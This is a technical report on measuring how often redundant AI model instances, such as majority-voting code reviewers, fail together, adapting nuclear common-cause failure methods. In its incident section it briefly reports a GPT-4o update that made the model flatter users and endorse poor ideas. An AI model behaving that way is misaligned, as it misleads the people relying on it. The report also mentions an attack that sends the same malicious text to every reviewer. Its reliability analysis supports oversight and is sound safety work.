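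The closest evidence for the code reviewers comes from models that check other work. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge whether an answer was correct, ten times for each answer. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts was between 0.50 and 0.93, even after the researchers separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Model size made no clear difference. The two highest correlations under the standard prompt came from a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 26 billion. The models were also poor at recognising which items they would get wrong, and their difficulty ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variation between items.

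Zhang and Martinez show that a statistical method that assumes independent errors can mislead a tester who doesn't know the right verdicts. The method underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 of their settings because it treated unanimous verdicts as correct. Allowing for correlation removed much of this bias, but it requires at least five runs per item, and the estimates were still poor when the model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Most companies will find it simpler to have people grade a few thousand answers.

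In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), twelve models each handled 73 aircraft emergencies three times in a simulated cockpit. In 30.6% of model-task combinations, some runs succeeded and others failed. When a failed run left out a required step, the same model had often carried out that step in another run. Qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash both succeeded on about 59% of runs, but qwen3.7-max succeeded all three times on 51% of tasks and gemini-3.5-flash on only 43%. Two models with equal failure rates can therefore differ in how strongly their instances are coupled, so a company has to measure ρ for the model it uses.

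These measurements of ρ range from 0.30 to above 0.9, so they don't support a single default value. Bhardwaj and colleagues' result is near the top, perhaps because they tested a narrow range of tasks and used a setting that made the agents' answers less random.

### What two runs per demand can determine

As the previous section showed, two runs per demand fix Q_t and ρ but leave the pattern of θ open. Liu works out how much difference this can make to a vote. Write A for the fraction of demands on which both runs fail. Restated for failures instead of successes, Liu's result is that a majority vote of three fails on at least

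A + 2(Q_t − A)²/(1 − Q_t)

of demands, and at most

3A − 2A²/Q_t

For the reviewers in the previous section, Q_t was 5% and A was 2.15%, so the vote's failure rate must lie between 2.3% and 4.6% for any pattern with the same Q_t and ρ. Two of the patterns compared there reach these limits. The rate is 4.6% when θ is either 43% or 0%, and 2.3% when θ is either 100% or 3%.

Liu also ran Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, on 496 GSM8K problems. In the first two runs, both were wrong on 32 problems, one was wrong on 23 and neither was wrong on 441. The conversion is as follows:

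- Q_t = (2 × 32 + 23)/(2 × 496) = 8.8%
- α_2 = 32/55 = 0.58
- β = 64/87 = 0.74
- ρ = (0.74 − 0.088)/(1 − 0.088) = 0.71

The formulas then give a failure rate between 6.6% and 9.9% for a vote of three. After Liu allows for having only 496 problems, the range widens to between 3.9% and 13.1%, which is too wide to show whether a vote would be better or worse than a single instance. Liu then ran the model nine times on each problem, and a vote of three failed on 7.7% of problems, compared with 8.1% for a single run.

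Two runs are sometimes enough to show that a vote of three beats one instance. Liu proves that this is guaranteed only when demands where exactly one of two runs fails are more than twice as common as those where both fail, which is equivalent to a β below 0.5 for a pair. The larger Llama model on GSM8K meets this condition, with a β of 0.45, but Qwen3-14B does not.

A vote among three runs can change the failure rate by at most half the fraction of demands on which two runs disagree. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' test without a handoff, two instances of the same model disagreed on about 8% of missions, so a vote of three could have lowered their 39% failure rate by at most about four percentage points.

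Two runs give less information about larger groups. For Qwen3-14B, Liu's formulas put the failure rate of a very large vote between 4.1% and 13.4%. The bound from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* in the previous section allows up to 25%. Liu's bound is tighter because it uses the fact that θ can't be negative.

With a third run per demand, the tester can count how often two or more of the three fail, which leaves only sampling error in the estimate for a vote of three. Ten runs per demand are likewise enough for any group of up to ten instances. Two per demand are enough to estimate Q_t and ρ, but a company that plans to use five reviewers should run at least five on each change in its test. If it can't, it should report the whole range. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same principle in their reliability certificate, which allows for every pattern of failures consistent with the counts.

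These estimates assume that the runs are independent once the demand is fixed, so they do not apply to agents that hand work to one another or to cached answers.

### Sampling temperature

The temperature setting controls how random a model's sampling is. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so its instances tend to give the same answer. Liu asked three small models whether the two questions in each of 8,192 pairs meant the same thing, running them at three temperatures, five times on each pair. The table shows the results for two of the models.

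| Model | Temperature | One run fails | ρ | Both of two fail | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 34.7% | 0.87 | 31.7% | 34.7% |
| | 1.0 | 37.8% | 0.43 | 24.4% | 35.9% |
| | 2.0 | 39.9% | 0.23 | 21.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 18.8% | 0.97 | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| | 1.0 | 18.8% | 0.88 | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| | 2.0 | 19.1% | 0.86 | 16.9% | 19.0% |

Raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 cut ρ from 0.87 to 0.23, and voting became more useful. At the higher temperature, a vote of five failed 2.6 percentage points less often than a single run. But single runs were so much worse at that temperature that the vote still failed more often than a single run at 0.2. Llama and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini followed the same pattern on a second task. Qwen's answers stayed highly correlated at every temperature, and voting hardly changed its results.

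A higher temperature may still suit a system that fails only when every instance fails. Two Llama instances were both wrong on 31.7% of pairs at the low temperature and on 21.4% at the high one. They also disagreed more at the high temperature, where at least one was wrong on 58% of pairs, compared with 38% at the low one. If either of two reviewers can block a software change, a higher temperature would probably let fewer flaws through but block more harmless changes.

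A value of ρ therefore applies only to the temperature at which it was measured. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 0.2, so their agents might have overlapped less at a higher temperature.

### Comparing pairs that fail at different rates

In the handoff, the second agent from the same vendor, ministral-8b, had a lower α_2 (0.74) than the one from a different vendor, gemma-3-12b-it (0.79). Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that failures would be less correlated across vendors. Ministral-8b's α_2 was lower because it is a weaker model. It failed on 51% of missions, while the first agent failed on 39%, so it had many failures that the first agent couldn't have shared. Even if it had failed on every mission that the first agent failed, its α_2 would have been only 0.77. Gemma-3-12b-it failed about as often as the first agent, so its α_2 could have been as high as 0.97.

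The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. For two instances of the same model, these odds are 2,177 to 189 and 52 to 3,582, which gives a ratio of about 790. The ratio is about 130 when the second agent is a different model from the same vendor and 107 when it is a model from a different vendor. Using a different model clearly weakened the association, but the further drop from changing vendors is small enough to be chance. The test included only one model of each kind, so it is weak evidence about vendors in general.

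The two measures diverged in a smaller test, which again used mistral-small-24b as the second agent but had a much stronger model, xAI's grok-4.5, as the first. Over 1,901 missions, grok-4.5 failed 33 times. Mistral-small-24b failed on all 33 of those missions and on 80 others. This makes α_2 only 0.29, which is the highest value possible with those failure rates and so isn't evidence of weak coupling. The odds ratio was higher than for two instances of the same model, but that comparison isn't reliable either, because there were only 33 joint failures and the agents' failure rates were very different from those in the main test.

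An analyst calculating a system's failure probability needs the fraction of demands on which both agents fail, and an odds ratio alone doesn't provide it. The odds ratio is more useful for comparing how strongly different pairs are coupled. If a tester publishes all four counts, readers can calculate both.

The "error-incoherence" statistic from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which is the share of a model's error that varies from run to run rather than repeating, can also mislead when failures are rare. A value near 1 is not evidence that instances fail independently. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that whenever a model's most common answer to a question is right, the formula counts practically all of the error on that question as variation, however rarely the model gets it wrong. Models B and C from the first section are right at least nine times out of ten on every demand,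 so both would score close to 1, even though a majority vote of three fails nine times as often with Model B as with Model C.

### From frequent errors to rare, severe ones

Most of these measurements come from models that fail on 7% to 73% of demands. The failures a safety case must address, such as leaking confidential records or deleting a database, might happen on one demand in 100,000. No experiment described here measures ρ for failures that rare, and it could plausibly be high or low. β is close to 1 if a particular phrase triggers the failure in every instance, and close to zero if the failure comes from an unlucky sample that could occur on any demand. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the chance that two instances both fail could therefore be anywhere from one in ten billion to one in 100,000.

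A tester can look for rare joint failures with fewer runs by running each demand once and then rerunning only the demands that failed, instead of running every demand twice. A demand's chance of being rerun is proportional to its θ, so the average failure rate in the reruns, excluding the original failures, is an estimate of β for a pair. For example, a million demands might produce ten failures, and rerunning each of those ten demands a hundred times would add only 1,000 runs.

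The estimate of β would still depend on just ten demands. If three of them failed on every rerun and seven never failed again, the estimate would be about 0.3, with a 95% range from 0.07 to 0.65. If none of the million demands failed, the tester could be 95% confident that Q_t was below about three in a million, but would have learned nothing about β.

Correlation is harder to estimate when testers record how much damage each run does as well as whether it fails. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) points out that the usual estimate squares each run's distance from the average, so a few disastrous runs count far more than their number would suggest. These outliers make runs on the same task look more different from one another, which lowers the estimated correlation and can make the instances look independent. The paper's remedy is to record first whether each run meets a minimum standard,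 then analyse the scores of only the runs that do.

Testers can also observe a larger number of severe failures by searching for attacks that cause them, then rerunning each attack to measure how often every instance fails. The results give β for the live system only if the attacks resemble whatever causes severe failures there. They do not give Q_t, which depends on how often such attacks occur in real use.

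## Estimating the parameters without a failure history

A tester who runs a million demands without a failure learns nothing about β, but the company may still need an estimate for its safety case. Nuclear analysts often have this problem, because a plant can run for decades without losing all its emergency generators at once. They borrow failure data from other plants or, when there is none, as with new software, score the design against a checklist. For AI instances, the borrowed values are far too low, and the checklists don't account for how a model's failures are spread over its demands.

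### Plant records

The NRC's database of common-cause failures, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains, draws on plants' own failure records and on the reports they file with the regulator. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) explain in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* that two analysts classify each event, a risk analyst compares it with the other entries, and outside experts do a final review. For 1997–2015, their search of the database returned 268 common-cause events and about 7,500 independent failures. The whole group failed in only 56 of the 268 events, and 34 of those 56 were in groups of two.

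Common-cause failures are so rare that one country's experience can't cover every kind, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. Several countries began pooling their records in 1994. The exchange is now in its ninth phase, which is due to end in December 2026, according to the agency's *ICDE Project Report*.

Many reports leave it unclear whether the components shared a cause, or whether a degraded component would have failed. Analysts express these doubts in the impact vector. One 1998 entry for a group of two counts as 1.8 single failures and 0.1 double failures. The method gives these values if both components failed and there was a 10% chance that they shared a cause. The remaining 90% chance of two separate failures gives an average of 1.8 single failures. A second entry from that year counts as 1.45 single failures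 and 0.025 double failures. This fits a case in which one component failed, the other was so degraded that it had a 50% chance of failing, and there was a 5% chance that the two problems were related.

Even pooled records may include only a handful of failures for one type of pump. The analyst therefore starts with a prior, a distribution of what to expect before seeing the data. For alpha factors, the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It acts as a set of imaginary past events, to which the analyst adds the real ones. The generic prior for a pair of components contains 22.4 single failures and 0.47 double failures, so α_2 starts at 0.47/22.9, or about 2%.

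If a new type of pump has ten recorded failure events, none of them double, the estimate falls only to 0.47/32.9, or 1.4%. With 200 events, one of them double, the estimate is 1.47/222.9, or 0.66%, close to the 0.5% that the counts alone would give.

Ma, Atwood and Schroeder calculated generic means from the 1997–2015 data for groups of up to 16 components. The table shows the means for the smallest groups, with β calculated using the formula for staggered testing, which suits most plant tests.

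| Group | α_2 | α_3 | α_4 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.0% | – | – | 2.0% |
| Three | 1.4% | 0.5% | – | 1.9% |
| Four | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The non-staggered formula gives a β of 4% to 5%. The measurements in the previous section put β for pairs of AI instances between about 45% and 95%, at least nine times as high.

### How firm the plant values are

The generic values have changed considerably. The mean α_2 for pairs was 4.7% with data from 1980–1995 and is now less than half that. Some of the change was unrelated to equipment. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder found that the updates from 2007 to 2015 printed one set of priors, but the software calculated the results with an older set. For pairs, the printed mean was 2.6% and the mean the software used was 4.1%.

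The estimate of α_3 also depends on how analysts count complete failures. Laboratory analysts convert partial failures from groups of every size to the size they are studying, but for complete failures they use a fitted curve, which gives 11.8 for groups of three. The usual conversion formulas, with a 50% chance that a cause would disable one more component, would have added 27 complete failures to the 12 on record and roughly doubled α_3. Using the curve was reasonable, because many of the 27 would have been extrapolations from pairs, but a factor of two is a large difference for a value that looks like a measurement.

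Ma and colleagues report that the prior means for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the generic ones, while those for strainers are two to three times higher. They now recommend a separate prior for each type of component. AI tasks probably differ at least as much as component types do, so a prior built from mathematics problems would be a poor starting point for code review.

Cause-specific alpha factors divide the same few events even further. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton's *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (2026) examines the NRC's set, which sorts failures into five groups of causes. About a quarter of the entries have an error factor above 20, which normally means that the upper limit is more than 20 times the median, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues consider entries with an error factor above 20 too uncertain to count as estimates. They would drop the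 most uncertain entries and ask experts for a value when someone needs one.

They also doubt that each failure has a single cause. In one example, humid air causes a pump to fail. The humidity came from a steam leak, but it did damage only because maintenance staff had left a cabinet unsealed. The database accepts one cause per event, and analysts don't always choose the same one. For one common-cause event, the main entry lists a construction or installation error, while the entries for the two individual failures list an inadequate procedure.

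The most extreme cause-specific value comes from severe environmental stress, such as debris that blocks several water intakes. Between 2006 and 2020, such stress caused 21 common-cause events and about 64 independent failures, which gives an α_2 of 22% for a pair, ten times the generic mean. Wishart and colleagues argue that these events don't belong in a parametric model, because they follow directly from a storm or similar event that the analyst can put in the fault tree. The same argument applies to an attack that sends the same malicious text to every AI reviewer. Averaging such attacks with ordinary mistakes would give a β that is too low during an attack and too high the rest of the time.

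### Scoring a design instead of counting failures

Analysts can score the defences of equipment that has no failure record. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat found 20 versions of the beta-factor model. Nine take β from failure records, nine take it from expert scores, and two combine methods.

Part 6 of IEC 61508 contains a well-known scoring table. The analyst awards points for measures such as separate wiring, different designs and staff training, and the total selects one of four values of β. These values run from 0.5% to 5% for a pair of logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. The table covers hardware, and applying it to AI instances could not give a β above 10%, however badly the system scored.

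One feature of the standard that does carry over is its use of one β for dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics miss and another for those they catch. The standard then adds the two shared rates. Software can detect a timeout but normally can't detect a wrong verdict on a software change. Suppose each reviewer times out on 2% of changes, with a β of 0.2, and gives a wrong verdict on 1%, with a β of 0.8. Shared timeouts then affect 0.4% of changes, and shared wrong verdicts affect 0.8%. The company can rerun the timeouts, so only the 0.8% belongs in the estimate of missed flaws.

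An older method estimates β by giving each of 19 defences a score between 0 and 1 and multiplying the scores. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single good (low) score can dominate the result. If 18 defences score 0.99, meaning that they are nearly useless, and one scores 0.1, β is 0.083. A company could get that one low score by running its reviewers in three separate data centres. This protects them against a fire or a power cut, but the reviewers would still have the same weights and miss the same flaws.

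Humphreys's 1987 method estimates β without a failure history by adding scores for eight features of the design and its operation. The worst score for every feature gives a β of 0.30, which is still below every value in the previous section for two runs of the same model.

### What analysts do about identical software

Shorthill and colleagues adapted the Humphreys method for software as part of US Department of Energy research on existing light-water reactors. They widened the range of β to 0.001–0.999. Almost half the available points depend on how similar the programs are and how similar their inputs are, and the rest depend on factors such as testing, analysis, safety culture and the design of the human interface.

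They combined these scores with a version of the beta-factor model that lets one component belong to several common-cause groups. Each group has its own β, and a component's independent share is 1 minus the sum of its groups' βs. A failure of A and B together comes only from the group that contains just A and B, so it isn't counted twice. If the βs add up to more than 1, the analyst can scale them down.

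Shorthill and colleagues' case study is a reactor trip system with four divisions. Each division has two bistable processors, which compare sensor readings with a limit and send a shutdown signal when a reading passes it. Logic processors then vote on these signals. All processors of the same type run identical software, and the study assumes that this software causes each processor to fail on 1.87 of every 10,000 demands.

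| | Bistable processors | Logic processors |
|---|---|---|
| β for processors in one division | 0.568 | – |
| β for all processors of that type | 0.429 | 0.568 |
| Independent share | 0.003 | 0.432 |
| Probability that a shared cause disables all | 0.8 in 10,000 | 1.06 in 10,000 |

The bistable processors get a lower β for the whole group because each division has its own sensors. The logic processors all have the same software and the same inputs, so one might expect a β of 1, but the table gives 0.568 because the system scores well on most of the other features. That treats 43% of software failures as independent, which is hard to explain, since two copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs should fail together. A good safety culture can make the software less likely to contain a fault, but that would lower Q_t rather than β.

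The independent shares are also in the wrong order. The bistable processors have more varied inputs than the logic processors, but the method treats almost none of their software failures as independent, because each bistable processor belongs to two groups and the two groups' values add up to 0.997.

Setting β to 1 for the logic processors would raise the probability that they all fail from 1.06 to 1.87 in 10,000, which is less than a factor of two. Shorthill and colleagues took their estimate of Q_t from a separate model of how software faults arise, and it could easily be wrong by more than that. For a system that fails only when every copy fails, improving the estimate of Q_t is therefore likely to be more useful than estimating β precisely.

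Ma and colleagues at the NRC distinguish two kinds of common-cause failure that people often confuse. An internal failure affects redundant channels of one digital system, while an external failure occurs when a digital system fails and takes down several pieces of equipment it controls. The researchers recommend that analysts model external failures explicitly. For AI, the failure is internal if three reviewers all miss a flaw, and external if a model service fails and stops the reviewers, the help desk and the document search at the same time.

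The software table can be used to score AI instances because its features include whether the programs and their inputs are identical. Three reviewers that have the same weights and prompt and review the same software change get the worst score for both. β is then between 0.48 and 0.999, depending on the other six features. With the case study's scores for those six, it is 0.568.

That range overlaps with the measured values, but the table can give the same score to cases with very different β. In the previous section, pairs of Llama-3-70B instances had a β of 0.45 on school mathematics and 0.81 on competition problems. Both tests used the same software and equally similar inputs, so the table would give them the same score, and even its lowest possible value is above 0.45. The table also omits sampling temperature, which can change the correlation a great deal.

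Using several groups makes the problem worse. If the analyst creates separate groups for weights, prompt and server and scores each at 0.568, the total is 1.7, which exceeds the maximum of 1. Scaling the total down to 1 would attribute a third of all failures to the server, with no evidence that the server had caused any. Using one β per group is sound, but the values have to come from tests that change one shared feature at a time.

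### Fleet-wide incidents as a failure record

AI companies have published accounts of faults that reached many instances at once, and an analyst could use these accounts as plant analysts use event reports. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and endorse poor ideas. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

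| Incident | Shared cause | Instances affected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | New weights | Every instance with the update |
| Misrouted Claude requests, August–September 2025 | Requests went to servers with the wrong configuration | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted Claude output, August–September 2025 | A faulty server setting | Some requests to several models |
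| Wrong word choices by Claude, August–September 2025 | A compiler fault that affected sampling | Some requests to several models |

Suppose the company's three code reviewers had run on the affected models. The GPT-4o update reached every instance, so the simplest impact vector is 0 single failures, 0 double and 1 triple. This assumes that the update made every reviewer unfit for its job, but the model still answered many questions correctly. If each reviewer instead had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the vector would be 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, with the remaining 0.125 for no failure.

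The misrouting affected only some instances. In the worst hour, each request had a 16% chance of going to the wrong server. If the three requests were routed independently and each misrouted request counts as a failure, the vector of probabilities for exactly one, two and three failures is 0.34, 0.065 and 0.004. But Anthropic also reported that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If the company's system sent all three reviews through the same connection, they might have succeeded or failed together, and the vector would be 0, 0 and 0.16.

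The nuclear prior for a group of three contains 57.98 single failures, 0.85 double and 0.28 triple. After the analyst adds the first vector for each incident, the totals are 58.32, 0.92 and 1.28. Essentially one event raises α_3 from 0.5% to 2.1%. The table shows how β changes with this prior and with a much weaker one, which contains one imaginary event of each kind. It uses the non-staggered formula because the incidents reached the instances at the same time.

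| Prior | β before | After the GPT-4o update | After both incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generic prior | 4.2% | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| One event of each kind | 83% | 89% | 86% |

The choice of prior makes a tenfold difference to the estimate of β, and the two incidents do little to reduce that difference. How the incidents are scored matters less, at least in absolute terms. With the nuclear prior, treating the GPT-4o update as a 50% chance of failure for each reviewer gives a β of 5.9% after the first incident instead of 8.7%.

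A larger problem is that the record lacks a count of independent failures, which is needed for the denominator of β. Plant analysts count independent failures as carefully as shared ones, but nobody publishes a report when one AI instance gives one bad answer. If the company's reviewers had also produced 10,000 independent failures, adding these to the weaker prior and the two incidents would lower the estimate of β to 0.08%.

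That figure is as misleading as the 86%, because it counts a fault that lasted for days as one event, the same as a single bad answer. If the company reviewed 1,000 changes a day and all three reviewers failed on every one for three days, the fault would have caused 3,000 triple failures, and β would be about 47%. An analyst can't choose between these figures without knowing how many demands the instances handled during the fault and how many of those demands they failed on.

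The record also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August, and its engineers deployed a fix on 4 September. Users' complaints helped expose both problems. A fault that made every reviewer miss one rare type of security flaw would produce no complaints until someone exploited the flaw.

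Uneven investigation also distorts the figures. In the NRC data, failures of unknown cause include only two common-cause events but about 438 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues suspect that analysts look harder for the cause when several components fail. AI companies are likewise likely to investigate a fault that affects thousands of customers and dismiss an isolated mistake as bad luck. Some of those isolated mistakes may be the first sign of a weakness in the shared weights.

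Plant analysts can pool data over long periods. Ma and colleagues, for example, describe updates every five years that use 15 years of records. The faulty version of GPT-4o, however, was in general use for only a few days. Its failures provide some evidence of how often OpenAI released bad updates in 2025, but little evidence about the weights a company will use next year.

The incidents are more useful as evidence for a separate event in the fault tree. Suppose a provider has one fleet-wide fault a year and takes three days to correct it. The fault is then present for about 0.8% of changes. If all three reviewers fail on every change during that time, they fail together on 0.8% of changes from this cause alone, which is nearly as high as the 1% failure rate of a single reviewer in the earlier examples. If the fault instead makes each reviewer fail independently on one change in ten, it makes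 all three fail together on only about 0.0008% of changes.

The company can find out which case it faces by testing its live reviewers every day on the same few hundred changes, for which it already knows the correct verdicts. If they normally get ten of 200 wrong and one day get 25 wrong, something has probably changed in the model or the servers. The test would measure the fault and also let the company end it sooner.

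### Whether to give redundancy any credit

*Common Cause Failure*, an online note about AI agents that advise nuclear plant operators, takes the strictest position. It says the beta-factor, MGL and alpha-factor methods "have no LLM equivalent", because they depend on failure histories for similar equipment and no such history exists for the reasoning errors of language models. It lists conservative bounds and a requirement to use different models as options, but considers it most defensible for now to treat all the agents as a single source of advice and rely on a human operator as the independent barrier.

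The note is right about the failure history, as the two incidents show, but the parameters can be estimated without such a history. An analyst who started from the nuclear prior for pairs, which has a mean of 2.0%, and added Bhardwaj and colleagues' counts for two agents with the same model would get an α_2 of 89.2%, close to the 90.0% from the data alone. For those tasks at least, a few thousand missions were enough to correct a prior mean that was too low by a factor of more than forty.

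An analyst can also bound a vote's failure rate without measuring correlation. If identical reviewers answer separately and each fails on 1% of changes, a majority vote of three fails on at least 0.03% and at most 1.125%, however θ varies across changes. The upper limit holds because a majority of three copies can be wrong at most one eighth more often than one copy. Giving the vote no credit means assuming it fails on 1% of changes, which is slightly below the worst case.

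Expert judgement can narrow the range further. Suppose one expert puts β for the three reviewers at 0.5 and another puts it at 0.95. The vote then fails on between 0.5% and 1.1% of changes. If the company needs a failure rate below 0.2%, the design is inadequate under either estimate. If it can accept 2%, a single reviewer is enough. The disagreement matters only if the target lies between 0.5% and 1.1%, in which case the company should run a test. In nuclear practice, Wishart and colleagues likewise recommend expert estimates for entries with too little data.

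The case for giving no credit for redundancy is much stronger for rare, severe failures, because an expert who has seen only tests on frequent errors has little basis for guessing how often instances will fail together. If each instance deletes a database on one demand in 100,000, a safety case should claim no lower rate for the whole group unless reruns of actual failures support one. But if a single instance's failure is enough to cause the harm, treating all the instances as one is unsafe, because it can underestimate the chance that at least one fails.

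A human operator who sees three agents agree may check their advice less carefully than the advice of one. If so, the operator is more likely to miss a mistake that all three share, and the analyst can't multiply the agents' and operator's failure rates as if they were independent. The company could test this by showing operators wrong advice, sometimes from one agent and sometimes from three that agree, and counting how often they accept it.

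## Deciding how much credit to give for using different models or prompts

The usual defence against a shared cause of failure is to make the components different. A plant can buy its backup pumps from a second manufacturer, and a company can run its three code reviewers on different prompts or different AI models. The analyst then gives credit for the difference by lowering β or the joint failure probability in the fault tree. For AI instances, this credit should be based on a test of how often they fail together, because visible differences, such as the vendor's name, predict this poorly.

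### From a new seed to a new developer

A company can vary the sampling seed, the prompt, the context, the fine-tuning, the model or the developer, listed roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

The seed is the number that starts the random choice of words. Instances of one model normally have different seeds already, so the measured values of ρ and β include the effect of this difference, and there is no reason to give further credit for it. The effect is also small. When Yu and colleagues ran three models on school mathematics problems, 32 answers with different seeds were equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent answers. For a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, the figure was 2.5.

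Yu and colleagues also gave each of eight instances its own prompt. On a mathematics problem, one prompt might ask for algebra and another for an estimate. Across five models and 12 benchmarks, ρ was lower than with a single prompt in 55 of 60 cases, by 16% on average. Average ρ fell from 0.48 to 0.31 on GSM8K but only from 0.51 to 0.47 on the harder MATH problems. In one case ρ rose by 90%, because a very small model was guessing between two options and the prompts pushed it towards the second.

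These reductions raised or lowered the average accuracy of a vote by less than two percentage points in each subject area. The Beta model from the section on large groups also predicts a small effect. If three reviewers each fail on 5% of software changes and new prompts lower ρ by 16%, from 0.4 to 0.34, β for a pair falls from 0.43 to 0.37. The majority then fails on 3.6% of changes instead of 3.9%.

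What the prompts ask for seems to matter more than how they are worded. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* compared a plain request for a program with a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. A majority vote of three programs delivered 41% of the improvement expected from independent failures when all three came from the same type of prompt, and 44% when the types were mixed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used 12 prompts that each checked a different aspect of a proof. They did better than 12 runs of the best single prompt, while one long prompt that combined all 12 did about as well as the basic prompt. A company should therefore give its reviewers different things to look for. It may then have to give up majority voting, since perhaps only the reviewer that checks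 passwords will notice a password flaw.

There is less evidence on varying prompts. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) compares two ways of voting on yes-or-no questions. In one, a single model answers three versions of each question, reworded by a model. In the other, three models answer a single version. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the vote over rewordings was on average 1.4 points less accurate than the best single rewording, and the vote over models was 3.7 points less accurate than the best single model. On two of the three question sets, GPT-4 answering the original question once was more accurate than either vote.

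Rosales and Miret report large gains from rewording for Meta's Llama models, but some of those scores are inconsistent. In one case, the three separate answers were each right 8% to 10% of the time, and the vote was right 39% of the time. A vote can't be right unless at least one of the answers is, so it could have scored at most 27%, the sum of the three rates. Giving instances different evidence changes their context more than rewording a question does. It was very effective in the simulated quorums described in the first section, although the researchers had programmed the faults themselves.

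Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The nearest evidence on whether fine-tuned copies make the same errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examines several hundred models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. One of Meta's Llama models can read images and is based on a text-only model. When both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A fine-tuned copy should therefore get no credit until someone has tested it on the company's own demands.

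Changing the model has a clearer effect. In one test in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured a ρ of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between answers from six models of similar accuracy. These models failed on about a fifth of the questions, so using two different models instead of the same model twice would lower β from about 0.84 to 0.54. In the study of generated programs, a majority vote of three programs delivered 27% of the possible improvement when one model had written all three and 44% when two or three models had written them. Using five programs instead of three did not raise the 44%. All twelve models gained more when combined with other models than when combined with extra programs of their own.

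Choosing a second model from a different developer seems to add little independence beyond choosing a different model from the same developer. Among 15 models that Chen tested, the average ρ was 0.53 for pairs from the same developer and 0.46 for pairs from different developers. On harder questions, the values were 0.40 and 0.38. Bhardwaj and colleagues' β likewise fell only from 0.95 to 0.89 when a different vendor's model received the handoff. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models had correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 on 500 everyday calculations.

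*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its measure exaggerates how much the models share because it subtracts the outcome from each forecast, so a surprising event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any blind spot.

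Kim and colleagues found that models agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a test with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A shared developer raised agreement by two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different developers. In the study of generated programs, however, stronger models had more distinctive failures, so an analyst can't assume that better models will be either more or less alike.

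Models sold under different vendors' names can still behave alike. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two.

Comparing models' writing may be a better guide to whether they will fail together than comparing their names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed them in pairs. Texts that compress well together share patterns. After correcting for how often each character occurs, pairs with fewer shared patterns failed together less often on ten separate benchmarks. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in meaning between the answers did not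 predict shared failures.

The relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning. It was also found by observing pairs, and nobody has shown that a group chosen this way performs better. A company could use the method to decide which models to test together, but not to justify a lower β.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment and its repeat

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification and the system takes the majority result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently.

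Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests to qualify, and 48 did. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the roughly 115 that would be expected if failures were independent.

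Of the 48 programs, 21 failed on at least one input. These 21 form 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different programming language didn't prevent this.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three.

| | Single programs | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
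| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
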